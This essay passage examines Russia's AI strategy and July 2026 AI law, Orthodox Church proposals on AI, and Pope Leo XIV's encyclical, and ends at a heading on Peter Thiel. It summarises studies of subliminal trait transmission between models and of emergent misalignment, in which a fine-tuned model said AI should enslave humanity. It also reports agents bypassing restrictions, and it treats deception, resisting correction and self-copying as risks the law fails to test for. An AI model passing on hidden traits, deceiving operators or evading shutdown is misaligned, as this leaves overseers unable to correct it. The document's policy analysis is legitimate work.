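Putin wants AI to cover "all sectors of the economy and all spheres of people's lives", as translated in TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He proposed renewing the national AI strategy to 2036 and adopting an accompanying action plan. He had approved the strategy by decree in October 2019, with 2030 as its final year. A commission he set up in February will prepare the changes, according to Эксперт's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*.

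According to the Russian news agency Regnum, Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be master of the world. He now says that owning the newest models guarantees neither technological superiority nor lasting development, and that a country must also reorganise its economy so that people and machines work well together. This view suits Putin because Russia doesn't have the newest models, but it may be right. Electric motors did little for productivity until manufacturers redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

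He wants the models to be Russian partly because foreign suppliers can leave. Many did after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and their Russian customers lost updates, repairs and sometimes the software itself. Kommersant reported him saying that Russia must not end up where someone abroad can press a button and everything stops. He thought it no less dangerous that someone might secretly use a program for their own ends.

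Putin also argued that Russia needs its own models because a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their minds. He said Russia must therefore set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training, which he called a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking". According to Kommersant, he also said that Russia must keep up with AI both to preserve its identity and to prove the superiority of its values.

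He acknowledged the danger from AI itself. In TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*, he said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and already bypass, or try to bypass, some restrictions. He wants rules on which steps an agent may not take without a person. But he proposed a way for AI to conclude and execute transactions and rejected "excessive bans". Vedomosti reported his forecast that agents would replace mid-level specialists in some fields.

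### The owl experiment

Putin said that science had this year confirmed his fear about foreign values, according to Vesti. He cited what he called "subconscious learning", as quoted by the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty, in which one language model passes its preferences to another of similar architecture through data. Researchers writing in English call this subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

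Cloud and his colleagues told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on those sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. It chose the owl about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also picked up bad behaviour. It sometimes recommended violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, including 666.

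The effect depends on where the two models start. A model is a long list of numerical settings, called weights. Call the original weights *w* and the small change that made the teacher favor owls *d*, so the teacher's weights are *w + d*. The student starts at *w*, and training adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Cloud and his colleagues proved that, when the changes are small enough, the student's first training step never points away from *d*, whatever the training data are about. Training on the teacher's numbers therefore tends to give the student some of the teacher's preference for owls.

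The guarantee does not cover a student that starts from different weights. When the researchers trained Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on numbers from an OpenAI teacher, Qwen did not pick up the preference. The two models must therefore start from the same or nearly the same weights, and the condition Putin gave, similar architecture, is not enough.

Putin said this result "certainly" confirmed that a model with foreign values passes them to its users. It doesn't, because people don't share a model's weights, and reading a chatbot's answer doesn't adjust their brains to reproduce its output. Even a model that picks up the trait when trained on the numbers did not pick it up when the researchers only put them in its prompt.

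Better evidence for his conclusion comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Those participants argued that side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. The experiment shows that an AI with a slant can shift its users' opinions, but it measured opinions on only one question, shortly after the writing, so it can't show that AI changes a nation's values. It gives Russians no reason to think that an AI whose slant their own government has approved would be an exception.

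Subliminal learning bears more directly on how Russian companies build their models. Russia's new AI law allows companies to start from foreign models that anyone may download. If a company then trained such a model on text written by another version of the same model, unwanted traits could pass between them because their starting weights match, even if Russian censors had read every line of the text.

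### The law of July 2026

Putin signed Russia's first law devoted to AI on 26 July 2026. CNews' *Мониторинг законодательства в области информационных технологий и телекоммуникаций за июль 2026 года* (2026) reports that it came into force on 1 September, except for some provisions that start later. Most of the law's important provisions start on 1 March 2027. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, describe a short framework of 13 articles that leaves the details to the government. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, reported that in October the digital ministry was preparing six decrees to supply some of those details.

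The law covers "large foundation models", which it defines as programs that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level, serve as a basis for other software, suit many different tasks and have at least a billion parameters. The billion-parameter threshold is low, since a model of that size can run on an ordinary phone, while the leading models need racks of specialised chips. To single out the models most likely to escape control, the threshold would have to be far higher.

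From March a developer can seek one of two official statuses for its model. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the conditions:

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | A company under Russian control |
| Data centres | In Russia and Russian-owned | In Russia and Russian-owned |
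| Origin | The Russian developer does all the work and can repeat it from the beginning | The developer may use components, including foreign ones, that have an open licence |
| Values | Must pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Must pass the same check |

Developers do not have to seek either status, but those with approved models can receive state support and train on government data. They may also train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely available, without infringing copyright. The government can reserve certain uses for approved models, and the drafters mainly had state information systems in mind. Thotahewage and Tarasenko note that the law does not prohibit foreign models, and that systems already running them by March 2027 can keep using them until September 2032 if they process and store their data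 in Russia.

The phrase about traditional values comes from the 2022 presidential decree that Shchipkov, the Council's deputy head, credits to the Council's debates. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The government has not yet decided how the check will work. Examiners could ask a model about marriage, patriotism or the Second World War and grade the answers. Such an exam would test the model's answers on these subjects, but not whether it stops when instructed to.

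The law comes closest to addressing the problem of control in its duties for developers of approved models. According to Firm.One, another law firm, developers must take measures to keep the model secure, write rules for its use, updating and withdrawal from service, and keep technical documents that allow others to judge whether it is safe to use. The government may also require precautions in particular industries. A strict regulator could achieve a lot with these powers, for instance by demanding proof that operators can shut a model down in an emergency.

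But neither firm mentions any duty to test whether a model deceives its operators, resists correction or copies itself. A law meant to prevent loss of control would include one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. The Russian definition of a foundation model is even worded as if people set the goals. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of a tool, though no sensible court would exempt a system that had acquired other goals.

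Elena Butaeva, a lawyer at a university in Kaliningrad, wrote in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that eight substantial articles were cut from the bill before the vote. She thinks the deputies hurried because the industry had asked them not to slow the technology down. Pepeliaev Group reports that the cuts removed detailed rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. The law contains no penalties and no right to have a human make a decision, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants.

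Kirill got only part of what he asked the Duma for in January 2025. He wanted AI that was sovereign and had Russian values, and the law promotes both. He also wanted a legal limit on AI's role in court judgments, but the law does not include one. It will require large platforms to let users label AI-generated content, but people who make deepfakes can choose not to label them.

More rules may follow. Vyacheslav Volodin, the chairman of the Duma, said deputies must return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year, according to the Duma's website. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that experts had published a separate draft on the safe use of AI, which would divide liability for a model's mistakes. The digital ministry has also asked to become the single centre for regulating AI. The ministry's officials warn in CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) that AI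 without safety measures could damage people's lives, health and property. They refused a request from the chamber of commerce to exempt online marketplaces. The government evidently recognises that AI can be dangerous, although its laws so far mainly promote independence and growth.

### What Russia has to work with

The government can reasonably claim that Russia is a serious AI country. Few states have companies that can build a large language model. In Russia, Yandex, the country's largest search company, makes the assistant Alice (Alisa in Russian), and Sber makes GigaChat. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that Putin said Russian researchers are among the most cited in the world. According to Regnum, Russia offers its models and training methods to its partners in the region.

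Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin went further in March, saying that Alice had already surpassed available foreign services, according to Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026). He was offering Russian technology to neighbouring countries, so the remark is best read as a sales pitch. His more modest point, that Russians like products that suit their language and culture, is easier to believe, because a model trained mostly on English text may write correct Russian but still misinterpret a joke or a contract.

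Some of these products are built on a Chinese model. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had also started from Qwen's weights when it trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, although it had trained a smaller model from scratch. Starting from Qwen is sensible because it saves a great deal of computing time, but it also means that Alibaba had made many of the choices about data and behaviour before the Russian engineers began. The engineers can change how such a model answers, but they can't easily find out everything it had already learned.

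GigaChat has a better claim to independence. Albert Bikbov, a columnist for Tatar-inform, writes that Sber built it from scratch, so its software can loosely be called sovereign. But he says the large Russian models run on American chips obtained by parallel import, that is, through other countries and without the manufacturer's consent. Regnum writes that Russian developers use "domestic" computing power. Both descriptions can be true if the computers are in Russia and their chips are American.

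The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to Russia since February 2022, but they still get through. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August that year. This may be enough to run a good national chatbot, but competing with the leading AI companies takes far more. Yandex's largest supercomputer in 2021 had 1,592 Nvidia chips, while the American company xAI opened a data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 of a newer type. Russian companies have bought more since 2021, but a buyer who depends on middlemen will struggle to place an order of that size.

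The conditions for sovereign status listed by Pepeliaev Group cover who owns the data centre but not who made the chips, so a model that runs entirely on American hardware could qualify. Its foreign suppliers couldn't stop it overnight, but chips fail and become outdated, and Russia has no factory that can make comparable replacements. The foreign shutdown Putin worries about is therefore still possible, though it would take several years.

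Putin acknowledged some of these limits. He said other countries spend much more and listed electricity, power grids and components among the bottlenecks. He also warned banks that AI projects might never earn back what they cost. *The Kremlin* (2026), from the Indian research institute Gateway House, counts 38 Russian AI companies and describes a state that keeps funding the industry despite sanctions and the emigration of specialists since the start of the full-scale war.

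Putin sees nuclear power as Russia's strongest advantage, according to RIA Novosti Crimea, and wants more reactors, large and small, to supply data centres. He proposed this on the same day that Kirill called AI a greater force than nuclear energy. More reactors would help with the electricity shortage but not with the shortage of chips.

### Whether Russia is specially placed to tame AI

Kirill argued that Russia has a special task because its people combine advanced science with sincere faith. Russian science is good, but American companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. If an AI escapes human control in the next few years, it will probably be a foreign one that Russian officials cannot switch off.

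A country can help control the leading AI models without building them. It could develop a way to test whether a model is deceiving its operators, and publish the method. Such work would suit Russia because it needs good mathematicians and much less computing power than training a giant model. But on 26 November Putin mainly asked for wider adoption, more data and more data centres. The most useful thing he said about control was his proposal to limit what AI agents may do without a person. If the Duma turns it into a law with penalties, Russia will have made a real contribution to controlling AI.

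Russia could also lead through diplomacy, but its record there is discouraging. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Russian diplomats argue that the subject belongs in a smaller forum in Geneva. That is a legitimate position, but the forum works by consensus, so any participant, including Russia, can block an agreement. Given this record, few governments would follow Russia's lead on restraining AI.

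A more modest version of Kirill's claim is easier to defend. Because Russia has its own developers, it can decide what the models in its courts, schools and hospitals may do, while a country that rents all its AI from abroad has to bargain with the supplier. This control gives the Russian state a responsibility towards Russians. The United States, China, France and several other countries have the same kind of responsibility towards their own people, and it does not depend on religious faith.

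### Two speeches on one day

Putin and Kirill both applied the word "sovereignty" to people's minds. Putin spoke of the sovereignty of Russian thinking, and Kirill of the sovereignty of all humanity. Putin worried that foreigners might use AI to shape Russian minds. Kirill shared that worry in his Duma speech, but in November he also feared that people everywhere might give up thinking for themselves. A Russian model with approved values would address the worry about foreign influence, but it would not address Kirill's other fear if Russians then believed all its answers.

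Putin and Kirill were closer on delegating to AI than the headlines suggest. In TASS's *People must learn to set complex tasks for AI, uncover new knowledge*, Putin says that working with AI does not mean "mindlessly delegating authority", a phrase Kirill could have used. On 1 October, according to Life.ru, Putin had warned the Valdai Club, a forum for foreign policy specialists, of a "digital totalitarianism" in which people obey algorithms that someone else has set. Putin's warning thus assumes that someone is behind the algorithm, whereas in Kirill's scenario with the robots nobody is.

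Kirill and Putin differed most over people whose work a machine can do. Kirill passed on the fear that AI might treat humans as a redundant link, while Putin saw an opportunity in replacing workers. He called AI a real chance to overcome the limits of Russia's shrinking population and staff shortages. He has a point, because a machine that fills a vacancy doesn't take anyone's job. In the longer run, though, the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* applies especially to Russia, where the shortage of workers gives the state a reason to look after families, which AI could weaken. Kirill, who devoted part of his Duma speech to the birth rate, should find this troubling.

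Putin also said that embedding AI in a company's operations can be irreversible, and that no ban can now stop employees from using it at work. He concluded that companies should reorganise around AI. For anyone who fears losing control, the irreversibility is a reason to go slowly.

Putin and Kirill spoke on the same day, and the Kremlin and the Patriarchate had the opportunity to coordinate the speeches, but their contacts don't show that they did. Putin's envoy read out the president's greeting at the Council that day, and Kirill had recently talked about AI with German Gref, whose bank hosted Putin. Such contacts are normal between a state and a church that work closely together.

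The shared themes do not show coordination either, because both men had raised them before. Kirill asked for sovereign AI in January 2025. Putin said at the previous AI Journey, in November 2025, that language models can influence the views of whole nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). Proof of coordination would require something like a shared draft or the testimony of an official who worked on both texts. The differences between the speeches count somewhat against it, since a Kremlin official planning a joint message would hardly have wanted the Patriarch to connect AI with the Apocalypse on the day the president asked the whole country to adopt it.

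## What the Church asks for and does about AI

On 22 October 2026, the Holy Synod, which Kirill chairs, made its commission on bioethics responsible for drafting a Church position on AI and other "high technologies", RIA Novosti reported. This was five weeks before Kirill gave Christians the mission of taming AI. The Synod renamed the commission the Synodal Commission for Bioethics and High Technologies and told it to involve other Church departments. The commission will also deal with ministries, scientists, businesses and public organisations on the Church's behalf, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. It must then submit its results to the Church's leadership.

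Kirill therefore spoke in November before the Church had adopted a position on AI, and it does not appear to have adopted one since. Its general statement of social teaching, the *Basis of the Social Concept*, dates from 2000. Tarasiy Borozenets, the priest who wrote OrthoChristian's survey of Orthodox views, takes from it the principle that technology must serve people and not subjugate them. This is so broad that few AI companies would disagree with it, and it gives little help to a priest whose parishioner asks a chatbot for moral advice.

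### Who is writing the position

Another group in the Church was already working on a document about AI. It belongs to the Inter-Council Presence, an advisory body that prepares Church documents between councils. Bishop Feoktist of Pereslavl leads the group, and Alexander Volkov, a Moscow priest, is its secretary. In June 2026 they reported that they had brought in specialists from church and secular universities, and their parent commission decided the work should continue, according to Radonezh. Everyone at the meeting received *Between Code and Conscience*, a book about AI that the parent commission's chairman, Metropolitan Kliment, had written with a professor.

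The Church's recent document on gene therapy suggests what may happen next. A commission of the Inter-Council Presence wrote the first version. The bioethics commission, founded in 2021, then took it over with Kirill's blessing, revised it with geneticists' help and published it for comment in the first half of 2026, according to the Moskva news agency. The Synod adopted it on 16 July, but the Bishops' Council must still review it, according to OrthoChristian's *Russian Synod adopts document on gene therapy and genetic diagnostics* (2026).

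This process lets experts and ordinary believers point out mistakes before a document becomes official, but it is slow. The gene therapy text may have spent as long as five years with the bioethics commission alone, and ChatGPT did not exist five years before Kirill's November speech. The commission could keep its AI document from becoming outdated by writing about duties that don't depend on a particular model, such as responsibility for a machine's decisions.

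In July 2025 a Church representative told Ferra, a Russian technology site, that the Church was talking to Sber, Yandex and two Moscow universities, as well as to Catholics, Muslims and Jews. In January 2026 RIA Novosti reported that the commission had signed an agreement with Technical Committee 164, which prepares Russia's national standards for AI. The commission's secretary, Archpriest Alexander Abramov, also announced an advisory council in which religious leaders would discuss the ethics of AI.

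The standards committee could matter more than the advisory council. A technical standard can specify that power companies keep a manual way to shut down their AI, or list the hospital decisions that a doctor must confirm. Russian standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but engineers use them. But at his press conference Abramov spoke about souls, developers' ethics and artificial priests, and RIA Novosti reported no request for standards of this kind.

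Abramov said that AI can no more have ethics than a pair of glasses can, and that the ethics belong to the developers and the decisions they build into the machine. But he also said that a developer "never fully knows the nature of the algorithm", according to RIA Novosti. Opticians, by contrast, know what their lenses will do. If AI developers don't know what their models will do, they should still be held responsible, but their good intentions don't guarantee a safe product.

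### Labels and the right to a human

The most developed proposal comes from Vakhtang Kipshidze, deputy head of the Synodal department that deals with society and the media. In March 2026 he told RIA Novosti that the law should require labels on all text, sound and images that people did not create, so that artificial assistants cannot pass as human. He also wanted people to have a right to deal with a human being, especially in state services, and thought the right to know whom one is talking to might even belong in the constitution. He based this on the Christian belief that both people in a conversation are made in the image of God, so a machine that imitates a person deceives someone who deserves respect.

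Kipshidze speaks for a Church department, so his statements have more authority than a parish priest's, but the Synod has not adopted his proposal. The AI law that Putin signed four months later includes neither the general labeling requirement nor the right to a human decision that he sought.

Labels would help with some kinds of deception. A company can easily have its telephone assistant announce that it is a machine, and an inspector can call to check. But a forger will leave the label off. Labels would do even less about Kirill's complaint that people take AI's advice as objective truth, because those people already know they are consulting an AI, and some may trust the advice more for that reason.

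In February 2026, Fyodor Lukyanov, a priest who chairs the Patriarch's commission on the family, made a narrower proposal to remove chatbots' "human likeness", so that children would not mistake them for real companions, and to notify users that they were talking to AI. The Siberian news agency Amitel, citing Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported his claim that the Church had repeatedly encountered mental illness and even suicides after children talked to neural networks. He gave no figures in that report, and children already in distress may be more likely to turn to chatbots. Even so, the precaution would sacrifice little, because a chatbot can help with fractions without a human name, a face or declarations of affection.

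Lukyanov also said that AI must not have legal personhood. A legal person, which can be a company as well as a human being, can own property, sign contracts and go to court. If the law gave AI systems this status, an AI could own a factory, and its developer might argue that the AI should pay for any harm it caused. Refusing AI that status keeps responsibility with people or the companies they run.

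### One bishop's idea becomes the Church's

On 18 October 2026 Bishop Feoktist told Vesti that the state, and Church and state together, needed to regulate both AI technology and what it produces. His model was the Church's Publishing Council, which reviews books for Church shops and decides whether to recommend them, permit them or advise against them. He thought the Church would eventually find a way to review AI content too and decide whether it was good for the soul.

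One review of a book covers every copy, but a chatbot writes a new text for every question. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each conversation, a service with a million conversations a day would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. More realistically, the Church could review finished works, such as an AI-written prayer book, or it could approve a model after testing a sample of its answers, though it would then be guessing about the answers it had not seen.

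Feoktist also said that every model has limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek, he said, avoids discussing China's policy towards Taiwan, and a model without limits would explain how to make a working bomb. He concluded that models used in Russia need training and limits too, including limits on manipulating human freedom, which he called a traditional value, Vesti reported. But a limit on bomb-making instructions protects people from being killed, while a limit on discussing Taiwan protects a government from criticism. A joint board of Church and state could impose both kinds of limit, and the second kind reduces the freedom that Feoktist wants to protect.

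Feoktist was speaking for himself when he proposed such regulation in an October interview. Kommersant made the proposal sound official by writing, in its report on Kirill's November speech, that it had been made "in the Russian Orthodox Church". Feoktist's opinion counts for more than most bishops' because he leads the working group on AI, but four days after the interview the Synod gave responsibility for the Church's position to a different body. In May, he had told TASS that he saw nothing wrong with using AI to explain the Bible if the user asked for analysis and sources, and the headline also attributed that view to the Church.

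The Synod evidently knows about this problem. At the October meeting it changed the ordination oath so that clergy also promise not to speak publicly in the Church's name without permission. Kipshidze told Kommersant that priests with large online audiences sometimes make irresponsible remarks, which unscrupulous journalists then attribute to the whole Church. The promise would not have prevented the confusion over Feoktist, because he presented his opinion as his own.

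### Sermons, icons and confession

Church officials are cautious about using AI in their own work, but they have issued more advice than rules. In December 2025, Kirill told Moscow's clergy that AI-written sermons alarmed him. Before the following Lent, Kipshidze told Daily Storm, a Russian news site, that conversation becomes poorer when a machine replaces one of the people, and that the Church must remain a place where people talk to each other. He did not announce a ban, which would be hard to enforce because a bishop can't easily tell which sermons a priest wrote himself.

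Yevgenia Zhukovskaya, a member of the bioethics commission, told Vesti in October 2026 that the Church should learn to use AI as an auxiliary tool without making it a teacher. A priest might reasonably have it find a passage in Chrysostom and then write the sermon himself. Feoktist's advice to ask for sources fits with this because users can look them up, but the KPMG survey suggests that many users don't look them up, and the advice doesn't work for them.

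On 11 October a Catholic parish in Novolukoml, Belarus, consecrated an AI-generated icon, nearly three metres tall, of Carlo Acutis, a teenage programmer who was made a saint in 2025. Volkov responded that the Church should be careful with such objects. He saw no real need for AI in worship and warned that it might bring harmful elements into a sacred space, according to Mosregtoday. Feoktist was much more relaxed, calling the icon a "liturgical experiment" and telling Vesti that many people had once looked down on printed icons, which now hang in most Orthodox homes and even in churches.

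The leader and the secretary of the Church's working group on AI disagreed in public within about a week. Feoktist's comparison is a good one, but a printing press copies an image that a painter made according to the Church's rules, whereas an AI model composes a new one. Volkov objects to losing the painter. According to Rambler, the bioethics commission has also been considering AI-made icons and whether church music composed by AI counts as art.

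The churchmen who have spoken about confession agree. Abramov called artificial priests a nightmare and asked who would take responsibility if a mentally fragile person acted on their advice. He imagined a "premium" priest who would talk for ten hours and a free one who would stop after fifteen minutes. He also condemned programs that make photographs of the dead speak, because the dead never agreed to the words, and Rambler reported that he compared the practice to necromancy.

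The Church would object to an AI confessor even if it gave excellent advice, because in Orthodox teaching confession is a sacrament and a machine cannot be a priest. This protects priests from being replaced by AI. Accountants and drivers have no such protection, because their employers need them only as long as they do the work better or more cheaply than a machine.

### Plans for an Orthodox AI

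In January 2026 the World Russian People's Council presented a plan to build an "Orthodox" AI. Mikhail Ivanov, a deputy head of the council and a regional legislator from Bryansk, said that Western models trained on "foreign values" might give Russians distorted information about religion. He wanted a model that strictly followed the canons of the Russian Orthodox Church and served as a reliable guide to verified sources, according to the Romanian Digi24 report *Rusia vrea să dezvolte un model de AI „ortodox”*. He said it would not replace pastors or automate faith.

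Roman Silantyev, who runs the Council's human rights centre, told Radio 1 that the model would answer questions about doctrine and help scholars read and translate damaged manuscripts. If someone asked it to hear a confession, it would refuse and send the person to church. Silantyev compared the project to Ruwiki, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia with vetted content, and said Russia needed its own network so that children would not find anti-Orthodox or anti-Russian views when they used AI.

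Konstantin Malofeev, a wealthy Orthodox businessman who owns the Tsargrad media group, had already published a more ambitious manifesto on Telegram. Orthodoxia News Agency listed him among the Council's deputy heads in March 2024. He called for an independent Russian AI on a sovereign internet, built by people with "Russian natural intelligence". It would be trained on texts ranging from the Gospels and the *Domostroi*, a sixteenth-century household guide, to Pushkin, Dostoevsky, the scientist Mikhail Lomonosov, the émigré philosopher Ivan Ilyin and Aleksandr Dugin. He presented the plan as a response to Putin's and Kirill's warnings about uncontrolled technology.

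Neither project appears to have produced a working model yet. Silantyev's is easier to build because it only has to find quotations and read manuscripts, and its users can check the results.

### What the choice of texts can do

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a passage. If the correct one gets probability *p*, the model's error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model produces sentences like those in its training texts, so the choice of texts influences what it writes.

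Malofeev's reading list is far too short to train a capable model from scratch. The writers on it may have produced 20 million words in total, or about 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many. A model trained only on Malofeev's list would have no information about antibiotics or the internet, and would probably write poor Russian.

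The builders would therefore have to start with a model already trained on a large part of the internet and train it further on the chosen texts. This can work with little material. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, then at OpenAI, wrote 80 short answers to sensitive questions, each reflecting values they had chosen, and trained versions of GPT-3 on them. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society* (2021), they reported that human raters found the resulting models' answers closer to those values. A few hundred well-written answers from Orthodox theologians might improve Ivanov's model more than all of Dostoevsky's works would.

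Dostoevsky would also cause problems, because he gave some of his best speeches to characters he thought were wrong, such as Ivan Karamazov, who rejects a world in which children suffer. A model trained to predict the novels learns Ivan's arguments as readily as the replies to them. The texts on the list also contradict each other. The Gospels tell people to turn the other cheek, the *Domostroi* advises a husband on how to whip a disobedient wife, and Ilyin wrote a book in favour of resisting evil by force. Somebody has to decide which text prevails, and the model will then reflect that person's values as well as those of the writers.

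Further training can also change a model in ways its builders did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues described training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, yet afterwards the model sometimes wrote, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. On a set of selected questions, it gave such harmful answers about a fifth of the time. The texts on Malofeev's list might not have a similar effect, but nobody could be sure of that just by reading them. The builders would have to test the finished model, including on subjects unrelated to religion.

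A safer program for Ivanov's purpose would search a library of approved books, give the relevant passages to the model and have it answer from them with references. The model might still misread a passage, but the user could check the book. Like the state's check on values, however, none of these methods ensures that a model stops when told to.

### Which measures would keep people needed

Most of these proposals are about deception, children or doctrine, and they could do some good there. But honest labels and approved icons would not stop an AI in charge of life support from deciding it had no use for people, which is the fear Kirill repeated in November.

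Kipshidze's proposed right to deal with a human comes closest to addressing the fear that AI could make people superfluous. If every pension office had to provide a person on request, the state would need to keep employing people who understood pensions. They would also notice when the program began refusing valid claims, provided they had the time to look and the power to overrule it. Without that power, they would only read out the program's answer. The right would be worth more if it also covered power stations, where it would mean keeping trained staff who could run the plant without AI. Kirill's request to the Duma for a legal limit on AI in court judgments would also help, by keeping judges in charge of at least one important institution.

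Lukyanov's ban on legal personhood would help less. It would stop an AI from owning the power station, but the human owners could still let an AI run it and dismiss the staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process in which people lose their influence without any machine owning anything.

The World Russian People's Council could have asked for more, such as Kipshidze's right to a human, which the legislators in the hall could have voted on later. Its panels on the day before Kirill's speech discussed the economy, families, young people, international law and pilgrimage, but Moscow 24's published list of topics did not include AI. In their closing document, the delegates added a general appeal for international measures and personal restraint. According to Vzglyad, Kirill told them that the Council's texts could influence the country's spiritual life and draw attention to the Church's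 position on important questions.

The proposals also leave out work and income, although Borozenets names the mass replacement of workers among the dangers of AI. He fears that people would lose the meaning they find in serving others through their work. The Church already has some teaching on income in the *Basis of the Social Concept*, where the bishops called in 2000 for a fair distribution of the fruits of labour, in which the rich support the poor, the healthy support the sick, and those able to work support the old. At the time, they could assume that healthy adults would be able to earn a living. If AI takes over most paid work, many healthy adults will need support too, and the commission could say that those who own the machines owe it to them.

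## Pope Leo XIV and Peter Thiel on AI

Pope Leo XIV has been concerned since he took office with what a society owes to people whose work it no longer needs. In May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with a letter on labour, and that AI was bringing another. He wants governments to regulate AI. Peter Thiel, a billionaire American investor who lectures on the Antichrist, thinks such regulation could bring the Antichrist to power. Kirill is closer to Leo on policy, although his view of prophecy is more like Thiel's.

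### The Pope's encyclical

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican published it ten days later. Popes use encyclicals to teach the whole Church, so this one has far more authority among Catholics than Kirill's speech has among the Orthodox.

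Leo wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'*. He noted that they have no bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. If a machine doesn't know what responsibility is, it can't take any, and the people who let it make a decision still have to answer for the result.

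The encyclical rests on the Catholic teaching that people's worth does not depend on what they can do. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, had already applied this teaching to AI, stating that human dignity comes from being created in the image of God and not from skills or achievements. On that view, a person whom no employer needs is worth as much as before. This is a better answer to the fear Kirill repeated than anything in his own speech, because it means that an AI that judged people by their contribution to production would be using the wrong standard.

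But a government can accept the right standard and still neglect people. Besides appealing to workers' dignity, Leo XIII argued in 1891 that governments should protect workers because states grow rich only by their labour. If AI does most of the work, that second reason disappears, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, and only the argument from dignity remains. Leo XIV seems aware of this. In a September 2025 interview with the Catholic news site Crux, he said there would be a huge problem if automation left only a few people with the means to live well.

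In the encyclical, Leo called for strict regulation of AI and warned of a "risk of dehumanization", according to Common Dreams' *Pope Serving as 'Chinese Communist Agent' by Criticizing AI*. He made more specific requests in his message for the Church's World Communications Day, published in January 2026. He asked companies to be open about how they design their models and not to let profit alone guide them. He asked legislators to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, and the media to label material made with AI. He also worried that a handful of companies controlled the technology, and he warned against consulting AI as an "oracle", the word some reporters later used for Kirill's warning.

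Leo presented the encyclical himself, a task most popes have left to cardinals, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*. He called AI an "epochal turning point" and warned against using technology to exclude or dominate people, according to the Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, attended with other AI experts. His presence suggests that Leo wants to reach the people who build AI as well as those who use it, though it doesn't show that Anthropic agrees with the encyclical. The Vatican also set up a commission on AI that month, five months before the Holy Synod assigned its own commission to draft a position.

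Neither Leo's list of what machines lack nor Kirill's remark that AI has no conscience settles how machines will behave. Olah studies what happens inside neural networks, a field that exists because developers can't easily tell how a trained model reaches its answers.

The argument from dignity does not depend on the end being near. International Business Times UK describes the Vatican as less interested in prophecy than in the temptation to pass human responsibility to software. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* does cite Revelation, however. It compares AI with the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, and notes that AI can speak, or at least seem to. It then refers the reader to Revelation 13:15, where the image of the beast speaks. The passage is a warning against worshipping something people have made, and that warning would be sound even if the end were far off.

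When he presented the encyclical, Leo asked Catholics to "stay awake" and to keep building as "artisans of hope", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Jesus also tells his disciples to stay awake in Matthew 24, but Leo used the phrase to encourage people to work together and did not suggest that the end was close.

### Thiel's lectures

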